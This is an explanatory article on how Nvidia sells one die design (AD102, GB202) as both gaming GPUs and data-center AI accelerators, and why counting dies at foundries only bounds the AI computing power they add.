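# One die sold as both gaming GPU and data-center AI accelerator

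## How one die becomes several products

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs to draw the images in video games, and researchers later found that the same kind of arithmetic suits neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. Chip companies now sell GPUs to consumers as gaming cards, which plug into a home computer, and to cloud companies and AI developers as data-center accelerators, which are boards or modules for servers.

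Some gaming cards and data-center accelerators use the same die design, called a shared die. A die is a rectangular piece of silicon that carries a complete circuit, which a factory cuts from a larger disc called a wafer. Nvidia, the largest designer of GPUs, uses one die design, the AD102, in both the GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40 accelerator.

Shared dies make it hard to work out how much computing power is going into AI. A chip manufacturer can count exactly how many AD102 dies it has made, but Nvidia and its customers decide only later how many of them will run AI.

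### From wafer to finished card

Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that the company relies on outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. The report names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries, which are companies that make dies to other companies' designs. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and hires contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package final products. Nvidia therefore decides what a die will become but seldom has the die in its own buildings.

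The foundry starts with a silicon wafer 300 mm across and builds up the circuit in layers over a few months. The pattern for each layer comes from a mask, a kind of stencil, and every chip design needs its own set of masks, so the foundry always knows which design it is printing. According to Nvidia, in its white paper on the Ada GPU architecture, the AD102 die in the RTX 4090 measures 608.5 square millimetres. About 90 whole dies of that size fit on one wafer. A foundry count, a tally of wafers or dies taken at the factory, can therefore be very precise about designs. (A tally of wafers also needs the yield, the share of dies good enough to sell, which foundries usually keep confidential.)

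The next step is wafer test, in which fine probes touch the contact pads on each die, send in test signals and record which parts of the circuit respond correctly. Large dies often have a defect. If defects fell at random at an illustrative rate of one per ten square centimetres, the share of AD102-sized dies with no defects would be e^(−0.61), or about 54%. Discarding the other 46% would be very expensive, so designers build a GPU from many copies of the same block, which makes it possible to sell dies on which some copies do not work. The full AD102 has 144 of these blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The RTX 4090 uses only 128, so a die with a few defective blocks can still become one.

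The manufacturer then bins the dies, assigning each to a product variant according to which of its units work and how well. A product variant is one of the finished products made from a die, with its own enabled units, memory, board, firmware and price. The manufacturer sorts by speed as well as defects, because two dies with the same number of working blocks can run at different speeds at the same voltage.

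To turn a block off permanently, the manufacturer uses a pulse of current to blow fuses, which are microscopic links in the circuit. It can also disable working blocks, so if orders for a cheaper variant exceed the supply of flawed dies, it can cut down perfect ones to fill them. The test result therefore determines the most capable product a die can become, but the manufacturer can still sell it as a lesser one. The manufacturer can blow the fuses at wafer test or wait for a final test after packaging, which gives it more time to choose the product.

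Packaging means cutting the die from the wafer and mounting it on a small base called the substrate. Wiring in the substrate connects the die's tiny contacts to the much coarser contacts of a circuit board. A packaged GPU is sturdy enough to ship and can be stored until it is needed.

The assembler then solders the package and its memory to a board. Shared dies use GDDR, graphics memory in separate chips placed around the GPU. The AD102 has twelve 32-bit memory controllers. One 2-gigabyte chip per controller gives the RTX 4090 its 24 gigabytes, and two chips per controller would give 48 gigabytes with no change to the die. The board design also determines the cooling and power supply. A gaming card usually has large fans and display sockets, while a server card often has no fans and relies on the server's airflow. For gaming cards, much of this work is done by add-in board manufacturers,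 independent companies that buy the GPU and sell the finished card under their own brands.

Finally, the assembler loads firmware, software stored on the board that sets clock speeds and power limits. The driver on the buyer's computer reads an identifier from the card and enables that product's features.

| Step | Who holds the die | What the die can still become |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Foundry | Any variant of the design |
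| Wafer test and binning | Foundry or test company | Any variant that its working units can support |
| Blowing of fuses | Test or packaging company | Variants with that set of enabled units |
| Packaging and storage | Packaging company or a warehouse | Variants with that set of enabled units |
| Board, memory and firmware | Contract manufacturer or board maker | One variant |
| Sale | Distributor, then buyer | One variant, for any use the buyer can find |

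The product variant is narrowed down in stages and isn't settled until the board is finished. A count taken at the foundry, the stage at the top of the table, comes before any of this narrowing.

If asked on the day of the count, Nvidia's answer would be a plan that could change while the wafers were still in production. Nvidia warns its shareholders that long manufacturing lead times, combined with wrong estimates of demand, have led to mismatches between supply and demand, and that it may place orders it cannot cancel. It therefore has a good reason to keep a shared die uncommitted for as long as it can.

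### Why people want to count at foundries

Tracking chips from the foundry is attractive because there are few foundries and every chip has to pass through one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. They judge it feasible to track every new AI accelerator of the kind their paper covers from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a known facility.

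Finding chips after they have left the factory is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which identified facilities housing 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. But satellites reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, because smaller ones start to look like ordinary buildings. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia data-center accelerator.

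The exceptions to "almost all" have already included shared dies. Samsung, rather than TSMC, made the die in the RTX 3090 Ti, Nvidia's top gaming card before the RTX 4090. The same die design went into the A40, a server accelerator. Counting chips only at TSMC would have missed both products.

### Measuring what a chip can do

A count of dies becomes useful only once each die has a number for its computing power attached. US export controls use total processing performance, or TPP:

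TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the computation a neural network requires. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number. A chip can often process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for both.

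Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. Its TPP is therefore 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285. Nvidia also quotes a speed twice as high with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, but TPP does not count this gain. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, about three times that of the RTX 4090.

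Performance density is the companion figure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The RTX 4090's performance density is 5,285 ÷ 608.5, or about 8.7. This ratio is meant to stop designers from evading a TPP limit by splitting a large chip into several small ones. Each small chip would have a lower TPP but roughly the same performance density.

Both figures depend on the product variant as well as the die. An AD102 with all 144 blocks enabled, running at the RTX 4090's clock speed, would have a TPP of about 5,945. Disabling blocks or slowing the clock would lower it. At the foundry, therefore, one can calculate little more than the design's maximum.

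The larger uncertainty is how the dies are used, which a foundry's count of dies does not show. A million AD102 dies would amount to about 334,000 H100-equivalents if they all became RTX 4090s and ran AI around the clock, but they would contribute roughly nothing to AI if they all went to people who only play games.

### Dies that go only to data centers

For the H100 and its successor, the B200, the name of the design is enough to show which market the dies will reach, because Nvidia sells them for computing and has never put their dies in a gaming card. Their memory and packaging also provide a physical way to check.

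Both products use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the GPU die, for its speed. A GDDR chip exchanges data with the GPU over 32 lines. The RTX 4090 has 384 lines, each carrying 21 billion bits per second, for a total of 1,008 gigabytes per second. A single HBM stack of the kind used with the H100 and B200 has 1,024 lines. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry thousands of such fine connections, so the die and its memory have to share one package with much denser wiring. TSMC's process for building such packages is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

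An H100 die has to be packaged with HBM, using TSMC's CoWoS process, before it can do useful work. Somebody checking a foundry's figures could compare the number of dies with the numbers of CoWoS packages and HBM stacks delivered, and a large discrepancy would need explaining. This comparison is practical because there are so few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates this type of packaging and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM.

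No such check works for a shared die with GDDR. Gaming cards and server cards use the same sort of package for the die, and both use GDDR chips. Knowing the memory supplier doesn't help either, because the companies that make HBM also make GDDR. A buyer's GDDR order is equally consistent with a plan to build gaming cards or accelerators.

HBM on a current Nvidia product suggests that the product is for data centers, but a product without HBM isn't necessarily for gaming, since the L40 data-center card uses GDDR. HBM is associated with data centers because of its price. Gaming cards can also use it, and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in that market, sold several that did between 2015 and 2019.

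Products with the same architecture name can use different dies. Nvidia describes its business as serving several markets with "a unified underlying architecture", and it uses the name Blackwell for both data-center systems and the GeForce RTX 50 gaming cards. An architecture is a family of designs with common building blocks, but its dies can differ a great deal. The B200, for example, is a Blackwell product but does not share a die with the gaming cards. A foundry count therefore has to be based on individual die designs.

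### Capability, product and end use

Much of the confusion about shared dies comes from failing to distinguish what the die can do, what the seller sells it as, and what the buyer uses it for.

A chip's capability depends on its engineering. TPP and performance density measure it, although both values may be lower for a finished product than for the full die, as the AD102 illustrates. The seller chooses which product to make from the die, and that choice shows in the board, the price list and the advertising. The buyer decides what the chip is finally used for, and that can't be determined from its engineering or the price list.

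A GPU's product category often doesn't match its use. Nvidia sells the L40 for data centers, but lists cloud gaming and virtual workstations alongside AI as suitable uses. Nvidia also expects more owners of ordinary PCs to choose its GPUs to run AI applications at home. Counting every data-center accelerator as AI hardware and every gaming card as gaming hardware would therefore misclassify some of each.

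Official rules sometimes mix the questions as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a US Commerce Department rule, includes a licence exception for certain computers whose chip has a TPP of 4,800 or more and is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The TPP threshold is about the chip's capability and the quoted words are about the product, but neither establishes what the buyer will do.

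End use can also change after the sale. A buyer can play games on a card in the evening and run a language model on it overnight, and a later owner may install it in a server. None of this changes the die or the foundry's record of it.

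## Nvidia's AD102: the RTX 4090, the L40 and their relatives

The AD102 is the largest die in Ada Lovelace, the GPU architecture Nvidia introduced in 2022. It has 76.3 billion transistors in an area of about 608 square millimetres. The GA102, the top gaming die of the previous generation, had 28.3 billion. The Next Platform, a website on data-center hardware, calculated that the AD102 has 2.7 times as many transistors in essentially the same area.

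Each of the 144 blocks in the full die has 128 CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its general-purpose arithmetic units, for a total of 18,432. Each block also has four tensor cores, which multiply grids of numbers at once, and one ray-tracing core, which calculates where a ray of light would hit the objects in a scene. The tensor cores do most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and their speed determines the die's TPP.

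Games use the tensor cores too. With Nvidia's DLSS, the GPU draws a game at low resolution and a neural network fills in the detail. The version released with the RTX 4090 also generates extra frames. Film studios and engineering firms use the ray-tracing cores in data centers to render images. The H100 has no ray-tracing cores, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA L40S for Omniverse* recommends the L40S, another AD102 card, to customers who need graphics and AI on the same hardware. Both markets can use nearly all of the die, which helps explain why Nvidia sells one design to both.

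### Six products

The table compares six products that Nvidia makes from the AD102. The RTX 4090 and RTX 4090 D are gaming cards, the RTX 6000 Ada is for professional workstations, and the L40, L40S and L20 are for data centers. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D and the L20 for China, to stay within US export limits.

Each TPP in the table is Nvidia's published speed without sparsity times the bit length, which is 8 throughout.

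| Product | CUDA cores | Memory | Maximum power | Cooling | TPP | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 16,384 | 24 GB | 450 W | Fans | 660.6 × 8 = 5,285 | $1,599 |
| RTX 4090 D | 14,592 | 24 GB | 425 W | Fans | 588.35 × 8 = 4,707 | 12,999 yuan |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 18,176 | 48 GB | 300 W | Fan | 728.5 × 8 = 5,828 | About $6,800 |
| L40 | 18,176 | 48 GB | 300 W | Server airflow | 362 × 8 = 2,896 | No public list price |
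| L40S | 18,176 | 48 GB | 350 W | Server airflow | 733 × 8 = 5,864 | No public list price |
| L20 | 11,776 | 48 GB | 275 W | Server airflow | 239 × 8 = 1,912 | No public list price |

The RTX 4090's speed comes from Nvidia's Ada white paper, and the RTX 6000 Ada's from Nvidia's companion white paper on its professional cards. The L40 and L40S speeds come from Nvidia datasheets hosted by the server maker Cisco (Cisco (2023) for the L40, Cisco for the L40S). The L20's speed comes from the retailer Scan's product page, *PNY NVIDIA L20 48GB Ada Lovelace Graphics Card for Datacentre Visualisation*. The RTX 4090 D has the same clock speed as the RTX 4090 but 114 enabled blocks instead of 128, so its speed is the RTX 4090's 660.6 × 114/128, or 588.35.

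The price gap between AD102 gaming and professional cards has little to do with computing speed. The RTX 6000 Ada cost more than four times as much as the RTX 4090 at launch, but its TPP was only 10% higher. Buyers were paying for twice the memory, lower power consumption and professional support. Nvidia could therefore bring in far more money from an AD102 die in a professional card than in a gaming card, as long as it could find enough professional customers.

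The three products with 18,176 CUDA cores use 142 of the 144 blocks, and the RTX 4090 uses 128. A rough calculation suggests that the defect rate does not determine how dies are split between the professional and gaming markets. At the illustrative defect rate used earlier, about 54% of dies have no defects and another 33% have exactly one. The blocks are arranged in 72 pairs, and an L40 needs 71 of them. If each defect ruined one pair and did no other harm, about 87% of all AD102 dies could become L40s, and any of those could become an RTX 4090 instead.

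The true percentage is probably lower, because some defects hit parts of the die that have no spare and because Nvidia also sorts dies by speed. But Nvidia would still be free to choose the market for a large share of its dies after testing them. It is also willing to disable much of a die. For the L20, it disables 36% of the AD102's cores, leaving 11,776, according to TechPowerUp, an online database of graphics cards.

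Nvidia also gives versions of the die their own codes. The L40's is AD102-895-A1, according to TechPowerUp. Counting packaged chips by code would therefore reveal more about Nvidia's product plans than counting wafers, because every die on a wafer is still just an AD102.

### Why the L40 scores below the gaming card

The L40 has 11% more cores than the RTX 4090, but its rated TPP is 45% lower, which is surprising for a server card sold partly for AI. Core count and clock speed don't explain the difference.

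Dividing the rated speed by the number of tensor cores and the clock speed gives the number of 8-bit operations that each core performs per clock cycle. For the RTX 4090, which runs at 2.52 billion cycles per second, this is:

660.6 trillion ÷ (512 × 2.52 billion) = 512 operations per core per cycle

The L40 datasheet does not include the clock speed, but one can infer it. Each CUDA core performs two operations per cycle, and Nvidia rates the card's 18,176 CUDA cores at 90.5 trillion operations per second in total, so the clock must run at about 2.49 billion cycles per second. The L40's tensor cores then come out at:

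362 trillion ÷ (568 × 2.49 billion) = 256 operations per core per cycle

This is exactly half the gaming card's rate. The same calculation gives 512 for the RTX 6000 Ada and the L40S, and 256 for the L20.

The L40's power limit is also a poor explanation. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA L40S GPU for Data Center Visualization Launched* (2023) identifies the rise from 300 to 350 watts as the biggest difference between the L40 and the L40S. More power allows higher average clock speeds, but a 17% increase in power would not double the speed of the tensor cores while making the CUDA cores only 1% faster. The RTX 6000 Ada also reaches the full tensor rate at 300 watts, the same limit as the L40.

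On Nvidia's developer forum, daniel.speck asked in *L40 vs. RTX 6000 Ada FP16/FP8 throughput?* why two cards with the same number of cores had such different ratings. He was considering both for several servers he planned to buy, each with four or eight GPUs. An Nvidia employee first suggested that it might be a typing error. After checking, he replied that the figures were correct but that Nvidia had not written them to be directly comparable, because the cards serve different needs, and he gave no technical reason for the difference.

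The L40 may still be faster than its rating. StorageReview gives it an 8-bit speed of 1,448 trillion operations per second with sparsity, twice Nvidia's figure, which would imply a TPP of 5,792. Oddly, the datasheets also rate the L40S at twice the L40's speed in most tensor calculations but at about the same speed for 4-bit numbers, as a forum user pointed out in *Tensor core differences between L40 and L40S?*. But Nvidia's white paper and datasheet both give the lower 8-bit figure, and an Nvidia employee stood by the datasheet, so 2,896 is the better TPP to use until somebody publishes a careful measurement.

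The most likely explanation is that Nvidia deliberately limited the L40's tensor cores, since the L40S uses the same die with the same number of enabled cores and runs them at the full rate. The motive is fairly clear for the L20, because a lower TPP helps the card stay under US export limits. That can't be the reason for the L40, which came out in October 2022, a year before the US government wrote TPP into its rules.

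### A limit on the gaming card

TPP also doesn't reflect a restriction on the RTX 4090. When a tensor core multiplies 16-bit numbers, it can keep the running total in either 16 or 32 bits. Developers usually choose 32 bits when training a neural network, because small rounding errors build up over thousands of additions. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 330.3 trillion operations per second with 16-bit totals but only 165.2 trillion with 32-bit totals. The RTX 6000 Ada's rating is 364.2 trillion for both.

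Tests on the previous generation showed this kind of limit. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) reports the speed of individual instructions on an RTX 3070 Ti gaming card and an A100 data-center GPU. Each block of the gaming card performed about 507 multiply-accumulate operations per cycle with 16-bit totals and about 253 with 32-bit totals, while each block of the A100 performed about 1,000 with either.

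The L40 has a different limit. Lenovo Press, which documents the cards in Lenovo's servers, lists the L40's speed with 16-bit numbers as 181 trillion operations per second, whether the totals are in 16 or 32 bits. With 32-bit totals, which developers prefer for training, the L40 is slightly faster on paper than the RTX 4090, at 181 trillion to 165 trillion. Its TPP is much lower because TPP uses a chip's highest score at any bit length, and the RTX 4090 scores highest in calculations that Nvidia has not limited.

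Nvidia had done things differently with the GA102, which it also sold in both markets. In *TF32 TFLOPs of GeForce RTX 3090 vs A40*, Antonis calculated from the number of cores and the clock speed that the A40 server card should reach 37.4 trillion operations per second in the TF32 format. Nvidia's published figure was 74.8 trillion, and a reply on the forum told him this was not a mistake. His formula matched the RTX 3090 gaming card, so each of the A40's tensor cores had twice the gaming card's rating. The server version of a shared die can therefore have a higher or lower TPP than the gaming version.

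### Where each difference is made

The table sorts the differences between the RTX 4090 and the L40 by where Nvidia introduces them.

| Where | RTX 4090 | L40 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 128 blocks, 72 MB of cache, 2 video encoders and 1 decoder | 142 blocks, 96 MB of cache, 3 video encoders and 3 decoders |
| Silicon or firmware (Nvidia does not say which) | Half the tensor speed when 16-bit calculations use 32-bit totals | Half the tensor speed in all 8-bit and 16-bit calculations |
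| Firmware and driver | Power limit of 450 W, no support for sharing between virtual machines | Power limit of 300 W, support for sharing between virtual machines |
| Board | 24 GB of GDDR6X at 1,008 GB/s, fans | 48 GB of GDDR6 at 864 GB/s, no fans |
| Licence only | No use in data centers, except for blockchain processing | Sold for use in data centers |

Only the differences in the silicon are permanent, so a die that Nvidia has turned into an RTX 4090 can never become a full L40. This is a modest limitation, because an RTX 4090 with 128 blocks is a very capable AI chip.

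Nvidia can change firmware and drivers after the sale, but it makes this hard for anyone else. The L40 has secure boot, which checks the card's firmware before starting it, and rollback protection, which stops the owner from going back to an older version. The sharing feature in the table, called vGPU, lets several virtual machines use one card as if each had its own. This is useful to a company that rents out remote desktops, but a developer who wants a whole card for one neural network can do without it.

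A well-equipped workshop can undo the differences that are on the board, and some workshops in China do this to rebuild gaming cards for servers. The main obstacles to using an ordinary RTX 4090 in a server are its size, its heat and its 24 gigabytes of memory. Display sockets don't show what a card is for, since the L40 has four of them, and fans don't always show it either. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada 48GB PCIe Active GPU* describes a workstation card with its own cooling that Lenovo offers for its servers.

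These cards can be very close substitutes. The user who started another thread on Nvidia's forum, *No speedup on L40s wrt RTX6000 Ada*, had seen no improvement from the L40S, the newer server card, over the RTX 6000 Ada. This is consistent with the datasheets, since the two cards have the same number of cores and nearly the same TPP, and the RTX 6000 Ada's memory is 11% faster.

### The licence clause

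One difference between the gaming and server cards is contractual. A GeForce card needs Nvidia's driver, and in the GeForce software licence on its website in July 2026, Nvidia states that the driver is "not licensed for datacenter deployment", with one exception: "blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". In practice, this mostly means mining cryptocurrency. The licence also forbids customers to use the driver to provide commercial hosting services.

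*Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018) reported the change in *Fortune* in January 2018, after the technology site The Register had spotted it. Under the clause, a company may fill a warehouse with RTX 4090s to mine cryptocurrency but may not use the same machines to train a neural network. The two installations are physically identical, so no one could tell them apart by counting chips at the foundry or inspecting the cards.

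Nvidia has not worded the rule consistently. A driver licence dated 27 February 2023 includes the ban on data centers but not the exception for blockchain processing. Neither document defines a data center, so a university with a room full of gaming cards would have to guess whether the ban applied to it.

The clause is also hard to enforce. Nvidia's licence covers the driver but not the sale of the card, so a customer who breaks the terms loses the right to use the software but still owns the hardware. Customers do not have to report where they install their cards. The clause probably has most effect on large cloud companies, which have lawyers, depend on Nvidia for other chips and have much more to lose than a small operator.

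Under the 2023 licence, Nvidia's driver collects data about the GPU, processor and operating system of Windows computers. Nvidia could in principle use this data to estimate how many RTX 4090s are in ordinary home computers. But most AI servers run Linux, which that part of the licence does not cover. A card missing from the Windows data could be in one of those servers, or it could be broken, unsold or in a computer that is never online.

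### From wafers to AI computing power

Suppose that an inspector knows that TSMC has processed 10,000 wafers of AD102 dies. The standard formula for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

Dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a 608.5 mm² die, the result is 116.2 − 27.0, or about 89.

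The 10,000 wafers therefore carry about 890,000 dies. If 80% are good enough to sell in some product, which is an assumption, there are 712,000 to sell. Multiplying by the RTX 4090's TPP and dividing by the H100's gives the total in H100-equivalents:

712,000 × 5,285 ÷ 15,824 = about 238,000

That is the amount of computing power available for AI if every die becomes an RTX 4090 and every RTX 4090 runs AI. In general:

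AI total = dies sold × share used for AI × TPP of the product ÷ 15,824

The inspector has a good estimate of the number of dies. The uncertainty about yield is fairly modest, since a sellable share of 70% or 90% would move the total to about 208,000 or 267,000. The other two quantities can change the answer much more. The next table shows the result in H100-equivalents for several AI shares, assuming for simplicity that all 712,000 dies go into the same product.

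| Share used for AI | L20 | L40 | RTX 4090 D | RTX 4090 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 13,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 | 26,000 |
| 25% | 22,000 | 33,000 | 53,000 | 59,000 | 66,000 |
| 50% | 43,000 | 65,000 | 106,000 | 119,000 | 132,000 |
| 100% | 86,000 | 130,000 | 212,000 | 238,000 | 264,000 |

The choice of product alone changes the total by a factor of three, from 86,000 if all the dies become L20s to 264,000 if they all become L40Ss. Some of this difference comes from limits Nvidia applies to identical silicon. The L40 and L40S have the same die and number of enabled cores, but the total for the L40S is twice as high.

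A foundry count would therefore give the inspector a useful upper bound on the AI capacity these wafers added, but no lower bound above zero. Whatever Nvidia and its customers did with them, the wafers could not have added a million H100-equivalents to anybody's capacity.

H100-equivalents also overstate the AD102's performance in some kinds of work. StorageReview ran a language model with 14 billion parameters on an L40S and on a version of the H100 that fits an ordinary server slot. This H100 has a TPP of about 12,100, roughly twice that of the L40S, but it generated text about 4.2 times as fast. StorageReview attributes the H100's lead to faster tensor cores and to memory with more than twice the bandwidth, which matters because the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly while generating text. The test used one model and one set of software, so the ratio won't hold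 for everything, but for similar work the table's totals for the L40S would be about twice as high as they should be.

To narrow the range, the inspector would need to know how Nvidia divided the AD102 dies among its products. Nvidia's white papers and datasheets for these cards don't include how many dies were produced or how many went into each product, and the StorageReview and ServeTheHome articles contain no estimates. Nvidia's revenue figures don't help much because the company reports revenue by market, and each market includes products made from other dies.

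Even with complete sales records, estimates of AI computing capacity would vary widely depending on how many RTX 4090s ran AI. Suppose, using invented shares, that Nvidia sold 80% of the 712,000 dies as RTX 4090s and 20% as L40Ss, and that buyers used 90% of the L40Ss for AI. The L40Ss would contribute about 47,000 H100-equivalents. That would be the total if no RTX 4090s ran AI, but the total would be about 57,000 if 5% did and about 95,000 if 25% did.

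The inspector also couldn't safely assume that all the server cards ran AI. TechPowerUp lists another AD102 server card, the L40G, with 24 gigabytes of memory and the note "GeForce Now RTX 4080 simulator". GeForce Now is Nvidia's cloud gaming service, which runs games on remote servers and streams the picture to the player. A sales record would show these dies going to a data center, even though they are used there to run games.

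## Nvidia's GB202: how dies move between gamers and data centers

In January 2025, Nvidia replaced the AD102 with the GB202, the largest die in its Blackwell family of gaming and professional GPUs. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the GB202 has 92.2 billion transistors and an area of 750 square millimetres. It is about 23% larger than the AD102, so a wafer fits about 70 whole dies instead of 89.

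HWCooling's *Blackwell* notes that TSMC makes both dies with its 4N process but uses a variant, 4NP, for the B200 data-center chip. An inspector at the foundry could therefore tell GB202 wafers from B200 wafers by the process alone.

### The products

The full GB202 has 192 blocks and sixteen 32-bit memory controllers. The RTX 5090 gaming card uses 170 of the blocks, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell uses 188. Nvidia sells the PRO 6000 in a workstation edition with fans and a server edition without them. In its white paper on the workstation cards, Nvidia says they use the "full" die but lists 752 texture units, which is 188 blocks at four units per block.

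| Product | Market | Blocks | Memory | Maximum power | TPP | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 170 | 32 GB | 575 W | 6,704 | $1,999 |
| RTX 5090 D | Gaming, China | 170 | 32 GB | 575 W | 4,750 | 16,499 yuan |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | Workstations | 188 | 96 GB | 600 W | About 8,060 | About $8,500 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Data centers | 188 | 96 GB | 600 W | About 8,000 | No public list price |

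Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, assuming 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is 1,676 trillion. Multiplying 1,676 by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704, which is 0.42 times that of an H100.

For the workstation card, the white paper's texture figures reveal the clock speed. The 752 texture units process 1,968 billion texture pixels per second, or one per unit per cycle at 2.617 billion cycles per second. Each of the 752 tensor cores performs 512 8-bit operations per cycle, as in the RTX 5090, so the card's speed is:

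752 × 512 × 2.617 billion = about 1,008 trillion operations per second

Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 8,060, or 0.51 of an H100.

The RTX 5090 D has as many enabled blocks as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia limited the speed of its AI calculations. This made its TPP 29% lower, just under the 4,800 at which US export controls begin to apply to many chips. Even a count of enabled blocks would therefore not have distinguished the two cards.

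The extra memory in the professional cards again comes from the chips on the board. The RTX 5090 has one 2-gigabyte chip per memory controller, for a total of 32 gigabytes, while the RTX PRO 6000 has two 3-gigabyte chips per controller, for a total of 96. Nvidia also makes the RTX PRO 5000 from this die, with about two-fifths of the blocks disabled.

Despite defects, Nvidia has plenty of choice between these products, as it did with the AD102. At the same illustrative defect rate, about 96% of GB202 dies would have no more than two defects, and an RTX PRO 6000 needs only 94 of the die's 96 pairs of blocks. The true share of suitable dies is lower, partly because a defect in a memory controller would rule out both the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090, but Nvidia could still sell many of the dies it puts in gaming cards for much more.

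### Revenue per die and per gigabyte

At launch, a gaming card with a GB202 die cost about $2,000, and a workstation card with the same die cost about $8,500 in early retail listings. Nvidia receives less than either amount because board makers, distributors and retailers take a share. Even so, the roughly fourfold difference is a strong reason to send dies to professional customers first, as long as they will buy more cards at that price.

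Memory complicates the choice. An RTX PRO 6000 needs as much GDDR7, the current type of graphics memory, as three RTX 5090s. If memory rather than dies is in short supply, Nvidia should care about revenue per gigabyte:

| | RTX 5090 at $1,999 | RTX 5090 at $4,000 | RTX PRO 6000 at $8,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per die | $1,999 | $4,000 | $8,500 |
| Revenue per gigabyte | $62 | $125 | $89 |

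The middle column reflects price changes in 2026. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* reported that the RTX 5090 was selling for more than $4,000. At that price, the gaming card sells for more per gigabyte than the professional card did at launch. Nvidia wouldn't necessarily earn more by making gaming cards, because retailers may keep much of the increase and the price of the RTX PRO 6000 may also have risen.

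Higher memory prices also raise the cost of gaming cards more, relative to their price. Each $10 increase in the price of a gigabyte adds $320 to the cost of an RTX 5090, or 16% of its launch price, and $960 to the cost of an RTX PRO 6000, or 11% of its price. Nvidia can pass some of this on to customers, but businesses that need a card will probably tolerate a price increase better than gamers.

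### What is known about Nvidia's choices

Nvidia does not publish how it divides GB202 dies between its products, so the evidence about its allocation in 2025 and 2026 is indirect.

The best evidence comes from Nvidia's results for the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia blamed high memory prices for weaker gaming sales, while strong workstation demand supported the wider category, according to Spilled's *Nvidia quietly drops gaming as a standalone segment in its investor reports*. This fits the arithmetic above, but the weaker sales could reflect customers refusing to pay more as well as Nvidia making fewer gaming cards.

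Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments have since risen from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. The total covers HBM as well as GDDR7, so it is weak evidence of how many gaming cards Nvidia plans to make.

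There is weaker evidence that Nvidia is deliberately moving dies away from gamers. Newsbomb's *Nvidia*, an article on a Greek news site, says Nvidia is considering cutting production of the RTX 50 series and that cards are increasingly going to data centers instead of homes. It doesn't give a source for the first claim or a figure for the second, so both are best treated as rumor. It also reports one RTX 5090 model on sale in Greece for €9,500, which is good evidence of scarcity at one shop but doesn't explain the cause.

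Governments can also change where dies go. IFP, a US think tank, wrote in 2025 that Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, a downgraded Nvidia card for China. The card's name suggests that it uses a GB202, although IFP does not identify the die. If it does, Nvidia would have had good reason to redirect unfinished dies to other products when the ban began, and doing so would not have changed a foundry count from a few months earlier.

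### Nvidia's new revenue categories

Until January 2026, Nvidia divided its revenue into five markets: Data Center, Gaming, Professional Visualization, Automotive, and OEM and Other. Since the quarter that ended in April 2026, it has reported only Data Center and Edge Computing (Our World in Data, 2026). Edge Computing includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks. Nvidia says the new framework "better reflects its current and future growth drivers" (quoted in Overclock3D, *Nvidia no longer reports its “gaming” revenue separately in its financials*).

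Edge Computing is the sum of the four smaller categories. In the quarter to October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of an Nvidia filing, Gaming brought in $4,265 million, Professional Visualization $760 million, Automotive $592 million, and OEM and Other $174 million, for a total of $5.8 billion. A year later, Nvidia reported Edge Computing revenue of $8.2 billion, up 42%, which also implies about $5.8 billion for the earlier quarter.

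| Quarter ending | Data Center | Edge Computing | Edge Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 10.2% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

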